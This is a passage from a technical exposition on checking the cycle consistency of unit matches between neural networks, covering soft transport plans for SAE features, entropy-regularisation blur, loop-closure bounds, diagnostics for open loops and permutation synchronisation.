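The fractions in the two directions can differ greatly. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 features on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. A feature in one SAE and a feature in another both responded most to *mom*, *dad* and *my*. On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. A round trip through the second feature therefore returns about $0.9875 \times 0.5476 = 54\%$ of the first feature's weight, and round trips through other features can return at most another 1.25%.

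So a loop through only two networks, which always closes for a one-to-one match and its inverse, can stay partly open here. In general, the share that returns to unit $i$ after going to B and back is

$$\sum_j \frac{P_{ij}^2}{a_i b_j},$$

which equals 1 only if none of $i$'s partners receives weight from any other unit. Continuous distributions don't have this problem. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, show that if two distributions both have densities, the optimal maps in the two directions are inverses of each other. A finite set of units with unequal weights generally has no such map, because some of the weights have to be divided.

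As in the one-to-one case, reversing the loop leaves every $L_{ii}$ unchanged, provided that we use the same plan for both directions between each pair of networks. The trace of $L$ is also the same from every starting network, but the networks can have different numbers of units, so the average share that returns can depend on where the loop starts. Since no unit can return more than its whole weight, the trace is at most the number of units in the smallest network of the loop. If we start from an SAE with 6,144 features and pass through one with 3,072, the plain average cannot exceed 0.5, however good the matches are.

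### Two tests that coincide for permutations

For one-to-one matches, returning to the start and agreeing with the direct match are the same condition, because we can undo the last step of the loop. Soft matches generally have no inverse, so there are two separate tests:

$$T_{A\to B}\,T_{B\to C}\,T_{C\to A} = I \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{A\to B}\,T_{B\to C} = T_{A\to C}.$$

A uniform match, which spreads each unit's weight over all units of the other network in proportion to their weights, carries no information. Every row of $T_{A\to B}$ is then the list of B's weights, and every row of $T_{B\to C}$ is the list of C's. Going from A to C through B spreads each unit over C in proportion to C's weights, as the direct match does, so the uniform match passes the agreement test perfectly. But after a full loop, unit $i$ gets back only $a_i$, its own share of the total weight, so the average return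 is $1/n_A$, the same chance level as for random permutations.

The return test has the opposite weakness, since it can fail when every match is right. Suppose A and C each have a single feature, and B splits it into two features that fire on separate inputs and have energy shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The row and column sums leave only one possible plan for each pair. Starting from A, the weight divides 0.7 to 0.3 in B, comes together again in C, and returns in full. Starting from B, the loop is

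$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}}_{T_{B\to C}}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\end{pmatrix}}_{T_{C\to A}}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}}_{T_{A\to B}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first feature gets back 0.7 of its weight and the second 0.3. The plain average is 0.5, and the energy-weighted average is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. The trace is 1 from every starting point, as it must be. The loop loses the distinction between B's two features because A and C do not represent them separately. Some people take such splits as evidence that single units are the wrong things to match, but the loop score alone is not enough to tell whether that is true. In this example, all three pairs pass the agreement test, whichever network is in the middle.

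If C splits the feature in the same way as B, the agreement test fails too. The direct match from B to C pairs the features perfectly. A route through A merges them and then divides each of them 0.7 to 0.3 again. Suvorikova and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement by half the sum of the absolute differences between the two plans,

$$\text{gap} = \frac12 \sum_{i,k} \left| P^{\text{composed}}_{ik} - P^{\text{direct}}_{ik} \right|,$$

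which is the share of the total weight that one would have to move to turn one plan into the other. In this case

$$P^{\text{composed}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.49&0.21\\0.21&0.09\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^{\text{direct}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix},$$

and the gap is 0.42. The energy-weighted return from B is still 0.58, so it cannot distinguish this case from the previous one.

The order of the networks affects the gap. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if each network in the chain only splits the features of the one before it and the plans are exactly optimal. Information is lost when the middle network is coarser than the two at the ends. For loops of SAEs with different widths, the gap is worth computing separately for each choice of middle network. A gap that appears only when the narrowest SAE is in the middle probably comes from merging features.

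If all networks have the same number of units, only one-to-one matches can pass the return test exactly, because a square matrix of non-negative fractions has a non-negative inverse only if it is a permutation matrix. Splitting a unit's weight among several others therefore makes the return incomplete.

### Why the best plans do not chain

The soft matching distance satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. It's tempting to conclude that the plans fit together as well, but the proof shows only that some plan from A to C is cheap enough. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, constructs it by chaining the two optimal plans,

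$$P^{\text{composed}} = P_{AB}\,\operatorname{diag}(1/b)\,P_{BC}.$$

The composed plan is permitted because its rows sum to A's weights and its columns sum to C's. The ordinary triangle inequality for the units' responses limits its cost. The best plan from A to C can't have a higher cost, which is enough to prove the triangle inequality for distances between the networks, but it may be a completely different plan.

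For example, suppose each of three networks has two units that respond in exactly opposite ways. We can draw the units' responses as directions in a plane, with the correlation between two units equal to the cosine of the angle between them. A's units point at 0° and 180°, B's at 60° and 240°, and C's at 120° and 300°. The best match from A to B pairs each unit with the one 60° further around, and so does the best match from B to C. Together they send $a_1$, at 0°, to the unit at 120°. But the unit at 300° is only 60° away from $a_1$, so the best direct match from A to C pairs $a_1$ with that unit instead.

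With responses scaled to length 1, all three distances equal 1. The composed plan gives a distance of $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$ on the same scale, well within the 2 that the triangle inequality allows. Yet neither unit of A returns to itself, and the gap between the composed and direct plans is 1, the largest possible value. A table of pairwise distances therefore doesn't show whether a loop closes, even if all the distances are equal.

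For some families of distributions, composing two optimal maps gives another optimal map. *Measure Estimation in the Barycentric Coding Model* (2022) calls these families compatible. Continuous distributions on a line are one example, because the optimal map between them preserves the order of points, but units' responses to thousands of inputs have no such order.

### Blur from entropy regularisation

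In practice, people often add a term to the transport cost that favours spread-out plans. Suvorikova and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log\frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j},$$

where the second sum measures how far the plan is from the uniform match. The solution is unique, which resolves ties like the one above by dividing the weight between the equally good partners. It is also easy to compute with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and the columns until both have the right sums. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, cover the method in detail.

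A drawback of soft matching is that it gives every possible pair some weight, even when we match a dictionary to itself. Take two features with equal energy and a similarity of 0.9, so that the penalty for confusing them is 0.2. When we match this dictionary to an identical copy, a share of $1/(1+e^{-0.2/\varepsilon})$ of each feature's weight goes to its own copy. The table shows this share, the share that returns after a loop of three such steps, and the gap between one step and two steps.

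| $\varepsilon$ | In place after one step | Returned after three steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 88.1% | 72.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.30 | 66.1% | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| 0.60 | 58.3% | 50.2% | 6.9% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the loop returns barely more than the 50% expected by chance, even though all the networks are identical. The gap grows at first, then shrinks because strong regularisation pushes every plan towards the uniform match, which passes the agreement test. Someone who reported only the gap could make it arbitrarily small by raising $\varepsilon$ far enough.

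Real dictionaries show the same blur. When Suvorikova and colleagues matched their 64-feature SAEs to themselves, 99.8% of the weight stayed in place at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, 68.8% at 0.30 and 20.8% at 0.60. Larger dictionaries contain more features that are easy to confuse. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, an SAE with 3,072 features kept 81% of its weight in place on GPT-2 small and only 29% on Pythia-160M. If none of the misplaced weight returned to its original feature, a loop through three identical copies of the Pythia SAE could return as little as 2.4%.

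A loop score from regularised plans therefore needs a baseline from the same dictionary at the same $\varepsilon$. For A, the baseline is the share of mass that returns to its starting feature when A is matched to itself and that match is applied for as many steps as the real loop has. B and C need their own baselines, since the features within each dictionary may be easier or harder to confuse. The difference between GPT-2 and Pythia shows that a baseline from another model is not a valid substitute.

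Even this baseline probably understates the blur between different dictionaries. A feature has a perfect partner in its own dictionary but usually has only mediocre candidates in another, which are harder to tell apart. When $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.03 to 0.10, the self-match of the 64-feature SAEs hardly changed, but the average number of partners per feature in matches across seeds rose from 2.7 to 5.7, by the entropy measure below. Repeating the loop at several values of $\varepsilon$ is therefore worthwhile.

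Making $\varepsilon$ tiny is also only a partial solution, because the plan then becomes sensitive to errors in the costs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if no cost is off by more than $\delta$, the share of weight on any fixed set of pairs changes by at most $\delta/\varepsilon$. For errors of up to 0.01, that limit is 10% at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and 33% at $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

### Scores to report

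The first score is the returned mass, $L_{ii}$, for which both averages are useful:

$$\frac1{n_A}\sum_i L_{ii} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i a_i L_{ii}.$$

The plain average gives a feature that almost never fires the same influence as one that fires constantly, while the energy-weighted average can depend almost entirely on a handful of features. Suvorikova and colleagues found that two or three features held about half of the total energy in SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 features on TinyStories-33M, a larger model of the same kind. Concentrated energy also raises the chance level, which for the weighted average is $\sum_i a_i^2$ instead of $1/n_A$. If three features hold half the energy, the chance level is at least 8%, so a weighted return of 10% would be at most slightly above chance.

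The second score describes where the rest of the weight goes. A convenient measure is the exponential of the entropy of each row of $L$,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k L_{ik}\log L_{ik}\Big),$$

which equals 1 if all the weight ends up on one unit and $m$ if it is spread evenly over $m$ units. In the splitting example, B's first feature gets back 0.7 and the other 0.3 ends up on its sibling, which gives a spread of 1.8. If the same 0.3 were spread evenly over a thousand features, the spread would be 14.6. The returned mass is 0.7 in both cases, but the first pattern suggests a split and the second suggests blur or an unreliable match. A spread of 1 isn't enough by itself, since all of the weight may have gone to a single wrong unit.

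The third score is the gap between the composed and direct plans for each pair of end networks. A small gap is evidence for the matches only if the plans are also concentrated, so it should be reported with the spread of the direct plan and the gap for a dictionary matched to itself.

All three scores include weight that was assigned to poor matches because no good match existed. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also compute the share of each feature's weight that goes to partners above a chosen similarity. Reporting this share for every step of the loop serves the same purpose as reporting how many units have a partner in one-to-one matching. Alternatively, unbalanced transport penalizes deviations from the row and column sums instead of fixing them, so a feature without a counterpart can leave some of its weight unmatched. Each row of such a plan should still be divided by the original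 $a_i$, because dividing by the row's new sum would hide the missing weight. The resulting fractions then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall accumulates around the loop.

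## The view that an open loop shows unreliable matches

If every unit in A has a true counterpart in B and in C, correct matches always lead back to the starting unit. An open loop then proves that at least one match is wrong, even if we don't know which units correspond. The argument's weak point is its assumption that true counterparts exist, but for activation matching we can replace that assumption with a measurable condition on how strongly the matched units correlate.

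### When a loop must close

Take a unit's activations on a set of inputs, subtract their mean, and scale the resulting list to length 1. Each unit is now a point on a sphere, and the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the angle from $a$ to its partner $b$ is $\alpha$, the angle from $b$ to $c$ is $\beta$, and the angle from $c$ to the returned unit $a'$ is $\gamma$. Then $a'$ is at most $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ away from $a$, so

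$$\operatorname{corr}(a,a') \ \ge\ \cos(\alpha+\beta+\gamma),$$

provided the angles add up to no more than 180°. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives the bound for two legs and shows that using distances between the points instead of angles gives a weaker one. If all three legs have a correlation of at least $c$, and $c$ is at least 0.5, the bound becomes $4c^3 - 3c$.

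If each leg of a three-network loop has a correlation of 0.95, the returned unit correlates with the starting unit at 0.58 or more. With legs of 0.9, this lower bound falls to 0.22, and it reaches zero at 0.866, where each leg turns by 30°. At 0.7, a common cut-off in SAE studies, the bound is −0.73, which is too low to be useful. Longer loops need stronger legs. In a loop of five networks, even legs of 0.95 do not guarantee a positive correlation.

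A unit must therefore return to itself if no other unit in A correlates with it as strongly as the bound. If its highest correlation with another unit in A is 0.3, a correlation above 0.91 on each leg is enough. If that highest correlation is 0.8, each leg has to exceed 0.98. When a unit fails to return, either at least one leg was weak or A contains another unit that correlates strongly with it. This holds for any matching method, because the argument uses only the correlations of the matched pairs.

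Some studies ignore the sign of the similarity, as Jedryszek and Crook do when they match SAE features by absolute cosine. The bound still applies, because we can reverse the sign of any unit. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) uses the same reversal in a proof about absolute correlations. With the sign ignored, a unit in A that responds in almost exactly the opposite way also counts as a close rival.

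In practice, few units meet the condition. *SharedSAE* reported a median correlation of only 0.77, even between two SAEs trained on the same model. For most such units, the bound allows an open loop, so finding one only confirms that the matches are weak, which is already clear from the correlations.

The worst case is also rare, because it requires all the units to lie in one plane and every leg to turn in the same direction. *When is correlation transitive*, a LessWrong essay, proves that for vectors pointing in random directions, the expected correlation over two legs is the product of the two correlations. Extending this to three legs gives an expected correlation of 0.73 when each leg is 0.9, and 0.34 when each is 0.7. But the units of trained networks do not point in random directions. A comment on the essay notes that correlation often carries over through a common cause but not through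 a common effect. Suppose $b$ responds equally to two unrelated features, while $a$ responds only to one and $c$ only to the other. Then $b$ has a correlation of 0.71 with both $a$ and $c$, but $a$ and $c$ are uncorrelated. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, so correlations can fall well below the product.

When the bound is inconclusive, one has to look for the cause of the failure. The causes below require different remedies, and several can occur in the same layer.

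### Near-identical units

Two units in A with a correlation of 0.98 are only 11.5° apart. To guarantee that a loop starting at one does not end at the other, all three legs would need correlations of about 0.998. Small differences between the networks can therefore make a loop return to the wrong unit, even if both units have highly correlated matches in every network.

If most failures involve units whose partner beats the runner-up by only a small margin, close rivals are the likely cause. For one-to-one matches, comparing the two correlations can mislead, because the solver may give a unit its second-best partner to raise the total correlation. A better measure of the margin is how much the total falls when the pair is forbidden and the assignment problem is solved again. In the earlier example where $a_1$ and $a_2$ compete for $b_1$, unit $a_1$ is matched to $b_2$, although it correlates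 0.1 more strongly with $b_1$. Forbidding the pair $a_1$–$b_2$ lowers the total from 1.6 to 1.0, so the match is much more secure than the two correlations suggest.

Another check is to group near-identical units before matching and count a unit as returned if it comes back to its own group. A large rise in the closure rate means most failures were swaps within groups. The groups should come from A's activations alone, because forming them after seeing which units are swapped will raise the rate no matter what caused the failures.

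### Inactive units

A unit that never fires has no correlation with anything, and the decoder vector of a dead SAE feature may point in an arbitrary direction. One-to-one matching pairs such units anyway. In one SAE that Jedryszek and Crook trained with a penalty on large weights, only 1,699 of 16,384 features were alive. If dead features return only by chance, the closure rate over the whole dictionary cannot be much above 10%, even if every live feature returns.

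To test for this, one recomputes the rate using only live units. Jedryszek and Crook call a feature alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The similarities fall into two well-separated groups, so the exact threshold makes little difference. In SAEs they trained on images of handwritten digits with a similar penalty, the seeds shared 12.5% of the whole dictionary but 22.5% of the live features. This filter uses only information from within each SAE. Discarding units because they match badly would also raise the closure rate, but it would hide the failures the loop is supposed to reveal.

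Dead features cannot explain every poor match. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained 54 SAEs with 512 features each on small networks that solve physics equations, and every feature was active somewhere in the evaluation data. When they matched SAEs from different seeds with the Hungarian algorithm, the average similarity of matched decoder vectors was only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1–2% of the pairs exceeded 0.7. A random direction in the same 128-dimensional space has a similarity of about 0.27 to the nearest of 512 other random directions. Many of the matches may therefore be close to arbitrary, and if so, an open loop made from them would be evidence of little else. Patil and colleagues, however, conclude that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions, which is closer to the view that single units are the wrong things to match.

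### Units without a counterpart

One-to-one matching gives every unit a partner, so a unit that exists only in A may be paired with a unit that is a better match for another unit in A. This can also leave units that do have counterparts with the wrong partners.

To see how much this matters, we can sort A's units by the weakest correlation on their path and compute the closure rate at several cut-offs, such as the 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 that Patil and colleagues use for matched features. If missing counterparts cause most failures, closure should be high among units whose three legs are all strong and drop sharply below some cut-off. If closure is low even among strongly matched units, we should look for close rivals instead, since the bound rules out other explanations when the legs are strong enough.

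Additional networks help explain why $a$ has a poor partner in B. If $a$ has good partners in C, D and E, then B probably never learned the unit. If $a$ has no good partner anywhere, it is probably peculiar to A. A low correlation with B alone is compatible with either explanation.

### Too little data

Correlations measured on a limited set of inputs contain noise. For roughly normal activations, a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ independent inputs has a standard error of about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, so a true correlation of 0.7 has an error of 0.05 with 100 inputs and 0.005 with 10,000. Correlations between SAE features can be much noisier because many features rarely fire. *Towards Universality* uses a million tokens of text. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 fires about ten times in that much text, so a few unusual sentences can determine which feature it is matched with.

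The natural check is to split the inputs in half and match the units of network A to those of network B separately on each half. Following one match from A to B and the other back to A gives a loop through only two networks. Its closure rate is the share of units that get the same partner from both halves. For language models, splitting by document is best, because putting neighbouring words in different halves would make the halves too similar.

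The result also gives an estimate of how often noise alone should keep a triangle from closing. Suppose 81% of units have the same partner in both halves. If errors are independent and the two halves rarely produce the same wrong match, each match is right for about $\sqrt{0.81} = 90\%$ of units, and a triangle should close for about $0.9^3 = 73\%$. The rate should be slightly higher with the full data. A closure rate of 40% would therefore need an explanation other than noise. Comparing the halves cannot reveal errors that occur in both, such as when a unit without a counterpart is always matched to the same wrong partner.

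### Solvers that stop at different local optima

Rerunning activation matching on the same data gives the same match unless there are ties. The result of weight matching can vary between runs because the algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues updates the layers in a random order, and it may be far from the best overall match.

Crisostomi and colleagues measured how much this matters by matching each of three pairs of networks nine times, changing only the solver's random seed. After each match, they averaged the two networks' weights. The table gives the test accuracy of the merged networks. Its last column is for their own pairwise solver, which uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to update all layers together.

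| Networks | Lowest of nine | Highest of nine | Mean | Standard deviation | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.018 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.020 | 0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.72 |

On the training data, the best and worst seeds differed by as much as 8.5 percentage points. The solver clearly causes some of the error, but not all of it. Networks 1 and 3 merge nine points worse on average than networks 1 and 2, a difference several times the standard deviation across seeds, so something about the networks themselves must make that pair harder to match.

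Accuracy also doesn't show how many units changed partners. To measure agreement between two runs, one can match A to B with one seed, return with the match from another seed, and count the share of units that come back to where they started. If agreement is low, one can run each pair of networks many times and keep the match with the greatest weight similarity. If the triangle closes better as the similarity of its matches rises, the solver caused at least some of the failure to close. Choosing the runs that give the best closure would invalidate the test.

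The Frank-Wolfe solver gives the same answer every time only because it always starts from the same point. When Crisostomi and colleagues started it from random soft matches in ten trials, the loss barriers of three merged pairs averaged 0.60, 0.64 and 0.92, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07. It too has several local optima, so a match it reproduces every time can still be wrong.

### Scattered errors and a stable core

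A triangle may have a closure rate of 73% because each match gives the right partner to a random 90% of units, or because 73% of units match correctly everywhere and the rest never do. Someone who wants to carry labels between networks would much prefer the second case, and longer loops can distinguish it from the first.

If errors are independent and each match is right for a share $p$ of units, a loop through $m$ networks closes for about $p^m$ of them. This ignores units that return by accident, which are few in a large layer. If a fixed share $q$ of units always matches correctly and the rest never do, the share that closes stays near $q$ for any loop length. If the rest instead match correctly with independent probability $p$ at each step, the share is about $q + (1-q)p^m$. The table shows three cases with the same closure rate in a loop of three networks.

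| Networks in the loop | Scattered errors, $p=0.9$ | Core of 50%, $p=0.77$ for the rest | Core of 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% | 73% |
| 20 | 12% | 50% | 73% |

All the networks in a loop have to be different. Going around the same triangle twice reuses the same errors, which can then cancel. In the earlier five-unit example, where units 4 and 5 swap places, three units return after one trip and all five return after two.

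The closure rate can level off even when a layer has no core of stable units. If a layer consists entirely of near-identical pairs, and each match has a 10% chance of swapping the members of a pair, the closure rate is 76% for a loop of three networks. It falls towards 50% as the loop gets longer, because after many swaps a unit is equally likely to be in either position. The resulting curve resembles that of a 50% core. Recording which units return in each of many different loops can distinguish the two cases. Core units return in almost every loop, while members of such pairs return in only about half of the long ones.

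Less extreme differences between units also slow the decline. If some units match correctly 99% of the time and others 70%, then as the loops get longer, the reliable units make up a growing share of those that still return. Estimating a return rate for each unit is therefore more informative than fitting a single $p$ and $q$.

Existing SAE studies suggest that a core may exist but don't test for it in this way. The features that Jedryszek and Crook found in all three of their SAEs could be such a core, but three SAEs form only one triangle. They also cite a procedure that reduces a dictionary of about 65,000 features to 197 that persist from one training cycle to the next. Each cycle starts with frozen encoder vectors from the previous one, so some of the persistence is built in. Ten independently trained SAEs would allow a better test, with loops of every length from three to ten.

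### Finding the bad match

With four networks, every pair belongs to two triangles, which often makes it possible to locate a bad match. If only the match between A and B is bad, triangles ABC and ABD stay open while ACD and BCD close, and AB is the only pair in both open triangles. But if the matches AB and CD are both bad and have the same loop error, all four triangles are equally open, just as they would be if AC and BD were bad instead. A fifth network, E, distinguishes these cases. If AB and CD are the bad matches, triangles ACE, ADE, BCE and BDE all close, which shows that every other match is good unless errors happen to cancel.

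Lerman and Shi turn this reasoning into an algorithm called cycle-edge message passing. It estimates the error of each match, meaning the share of units to which it gives a wrong partner. The estimate for the match between networks $i$ and $j$ starts as the average loop error of all the triangles that contain it. This is unfair to good matches that share a triangle with a bad one, so the algorithm then repeatedly computes a weighted average,

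$$s_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_k e^{-\beta(s_{ik}+s_{jk})}\, d_{ijk}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta(s_{ik}+s_{jk})}},$$

where $d_{ijk}$ is the loop error of the triangle through network $k$, and $s_{ik}$ and $s_{jk}$ are the current estimates for its other two matches. A triangle counts for little if those matches look bad. The number $\beta$ starts small, because the first estimates are rough, and grows with each round.

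Suppose five networks have one bad match, AB, which gives 40% of units the wrong partner. All three triangles that contain AB have a loop error of 0.4, so its estimate starts at 0.4. The good match AC belongs to one open triangle and two closed ones, so its estimate starts at 0.133. One round with $\beta = 5$ lowers the estimate for AC to 0.025, and another with $\beta = 10$ lowers it to 0.004, while the estimate for AB stays at 0.4.

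The algorithm provably finds the exact errors if, for every match, fewer than one fifth of its triangles contain another bad match. For a version that ignores suspicious triangles instead of giving them less weight, the limit is one quarter. The bad matches can be wrong in any way, even deliberately. If all pairs are matched, even a single bad match means that the first condition requires at least eight networks and the second at least seven, though the example shows that the algorithm can succeed with fewer. Lerman and Shi also prove that if bad matches occur at random and are random permutations, the algorithm can tolerate any proportion of them below 100%, given enough networks.

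The greater obstacle for neural networks is that hardly any match is entirely right. If the good matches have errors of up to $\delta$, the guarantee for the version that ignores suspicious triangles weakens. With the best settings, its estimates can still be off by

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-4\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest share of any match's triangles that contain another bad match. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 33 percentage points. The method can therefore single out a match that is much worse than the others, but we should not rely on it to rank matches that are all mediocre.

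A loop may also stay open because of a whole network rather than a single match. If network B learned something unusual, all its matches are poor and every triangle that includes B stays open. Leaving out one network at a time reveals this, because the remaining triangles close when B is excluded.

When networks are matched in order to merge them, the accuracy of the merged pairs provides evidence that doesn't depend on loops. Crisostomi and colleagues describe three ResNet50 classifiers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a$ merges well with $b$ and $b$ with $c$, but $a$ merges badly with $c$. They suspect this is due to differences in how the networks were trained. Here it would make sense to compare the direct match from $a$ to $c$ with the composed match through $b$ before concluding that the match in either of the two good pairs is unreliable.

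Judging a match as a whole is crude if it is right for some units and wrong for others. *Scalable Cluster-Consistency Statistics for Robust Multi-Object Matching* instead scores individual pairs of matched points in photographs, so that a program can discard the bad pairs and keep the rest of the match. A simple version for neural networks would take each matched pair of units in A and B and count how many of the other networks also connect them, when the matches are followed from A through that network to B. With ten networks, there are eight such routes. If each match is right for 90% of units and errors are scattered, an average of 6.5 routes will connect a correct pair, and usually none will connect a randomly wrong pair.

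## The view that consistency should be built into the matching

A matching method can make open loops impossible from the start, rather than match networks pair by pair and then search for errors. The argument for this is that being the same unit is transitive. If $a$ is the same unit as $b$ and $b$ is the same unit as $c$, then $a$ must be the same unit as $c$. Pairwise matching does not enforce this. It also leaves evidence unused, because the direct match from A to C ignores anything that could be learned from B about either network.

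Averaging the weights of three or more networks requires consistent matches, because we must first put the units of every network in the same order. Reordering B and C to fit A also determines how B lines up with C, even if matching B and C directly would have given a different result.

### A common reference space

Imagine a list of $n$ units that belongs to no network in particular. This is the common reference space, which some papers call the universe. For each network X, let $P_X$ be the permutation that carries the units on the list to the units of X. To get from A to B, we go back from A to the list and then on to B:

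$$P_{BA} = P_B P_A^\top .$$

Around a loop, everything cancels:

$$P_{AC}\,P_{CB}\,P_{BA} = P_A \underbrace{P_C^\top P_C}_{I}\,\underbrace{P_B^\top P_B}_{I}\,P_A^\top = P_A P_A^\top = I .$$

Longer loops cancel in the same way. Conversely, as Pachauri and colleagues point out, every consistent set of one-to-one matches can be written in this form. If we use A's own order as the list, then $P_A = I$, $P_B = P_{BA}$ and $P_C = P_{CA}$, and consistency gives $P_{CB} = P_{CA}P_{AB} = P_C P_B^\top$. For ten networks, we therefore need nine permutations instead of 45 pairwise matches.

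The list has exactly $n$ places, and every network has to fill all of them. If A and B share a unit that C never learned, one of C's other units has to take that place, and the loop through that unit closes even though the match is wrong.

### Using one network as the reference

The simplest common reference space is one of the networks, say A. We match all the others to A and ignore the direct matches between them. Errors then add up for every pair that doesn't include A. If each match to A is right for 90% of units and the errors are scattered, the resulting match between B and C is right for about 81%.

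The choice of reference can matter a great deal. Crisostomi and colleagues merged five ResNet20 image classifiers five times, each time with a different network as the reference. The merged network's accuracy varied widely and was as low as 65% with the worst reference. Their method, C²M³, needs no reference and did about as well as the best of the five. Trying all five and keeping the one that does best on validation data would presumably give a similar result. This takes ten pairwise matches for five networks, but 190 for twenty.

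### Permutation synchronisation

In permutation synchronisation, Pachauri and colleagues use all the pairwise matches instead of only those to a reference. They look for the consistent set of matches that agrees with the pairwise ones on as many units as possible. An exact search would take too much computation, so they solve an easier problem and round the result.

The first step is to stack all the matches in one large matrix. For three networks,

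$$T = \begin{pmatrix} I & P_{AB} & P_{AC}\\ P_{BA} & I & P_{BC}\\ P_{CA} & P_{CB} & I\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the matches are consistent, every block has the form $P_X P_Y^\top$, so

$$T = UU^\top, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} P_A\\ P_B\\ P_C\end{pmatrix}.$$

$U$ has $n$ columns, one for each place on the common list, and each column marks the unit that fills that place in each network. $T$ therefore has rank $n$, although it has $Nn$ rows for $N$ networks. Since $U^\top U = N I$, we have $TU = NU$, so each column of $U$ is an eigenvector of $T$ with eigenvalue $N$, and all other eigenvalues are zero.

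Real matches are not consistent, so $T$ has a higher rank. The second step is to compute the $n$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply them by $\sqrt N$ to get an estimate of $U$. This estimate may be rotated, because eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue are not unique, but the rotation cancels in $UU^\top$.

The third step turns the result back into permutations. The blocks in the first column of $UU^\top$ estimate the matches from A to every network, but their entries are no longer just zeros and ones. The Hungarian algorithm finds the closest permutation $P_X$ for each block. The match from X to Y is then $P_Y P_X^\top$, so composing the matches around any loop gives the identity.

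We can apply this to the earlier five-unit example, where changing the match between A and C swapped units 4 and 5. Before the change, $T$ has five eigenvalues of 3 and ten of 0. Afterward, it has four eigenvalues of 3 and two of 2, so the fifth eigenvector is not determined. This is expected, because with only three networks we can't tell which of the three matches is wrong. If we add a fourth network whose matches to the others are all correct, the fifth eigenvalue is 3.24 and the sixth is 2. The estimated block for A and C now gives units 4 and 5 a value of 0.78 for their correct partners and 0.22 for the wrong ones, so rounding repairs the match.

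The blocks can be permutations, but they can also hold similarities, or zeros for a unit with no counterpart in the other network, as long as the block for B to A is the transpose of the block for A to B.

With many networks, the method tolerates a lot of noise. Pachauri and colleagues compare how much independent random noise each approach tolerates when it is added to every entry of $T$. For 100 sets of 30 objects, their condition for recovering the right permutations one pair at a time is that the noise has a standard deviation below 0.03. For synchronisation, they estimate that the limit is about 1.2, though this estimate holds only for large problems. In simulations with enough sets, they recovered every match even when most of the pairwise matches were random.

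The gains on photographs were smaller. Synchronisation lowered the error from 0.74 to 0.64 in 16 images of a building with 25 similar-looking points, and from 0.92 to 0.70 in 20 images of books on a table. Look-alike points cause the same mistakes in many pairs of images, so they don't average out. Neural networks probably have this problem too, since a unit without a counterpart may get the same wrong partner repeatedly.

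Later methods mostly change the last step. *A Novel and Optimal Spectral Method for Permutation Synchronization* (2023) avoids relying on the first network's block, whose noise otherwise affects every estimate. *Fast entropy-regularized SDP relaxations for permutation synchronization* (2025) explains that MatchEIG rounds each pair's block directly. This is faster than the Hungarian algorithm, but it can make the matches inconsistent around loops again because nothing requires the rounded blocks to agree. MatchFAME, which the same paper calls the state of the art, weights each match by passing messages between loops, much like the algorithm of Lerman and Shi.

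Size is an obstacle for SAEs. Matching ten dictionaries of 32,768 features each requires 32,768 eigenvectors with 327,680 entries apiece, which take up about 43 gigabytes of memory in single precision.

### Matching all networks and layers together

Synchronisation starts from finished matches and does not use the weights or activations again. This is a drawback for weight matching, because synchronising each layer separately ignores the dependence between neighbouring layers. C²M³ instead computes the permutations for all networks and layers together.

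Let $W_{X,\ell}$ be the weights of layer $\ell$ in network X. Moving them into the common reference space reorders the rows by this layer's permutation and the columns by the previous layer's:

$$\tilde W_{X,\ell} = P_{X,\ell}^\top\, W_{X,\ell}\, P_{X,\ell-1},$$

where $P_{X,0} = I$ because the inputs already have a fixed order. Crisostomi and colleagues then maximise the total similarity between the reordered weights,

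$$\sum_{X\neq Y}\sum_{\ell}\,\langle \tilde W_{X,\ell},\, \tilde W_{Y,\ell}\rangle ,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. For a single layer, we can rewrite the sum over pairs of networks as

$$\Big\lVert \sum_X \tilde W_{X,\ell} \Big\rVert_F^2 - \sum_X \lVert \tilde W_{X,\ell} \rVert_F^2 .$$

Reordering doesn't change the second term, so the method in effect makes the weights of the averaged network as large as possible. This makes sense because the weights of badly aligned networks partly cancel when we average them.

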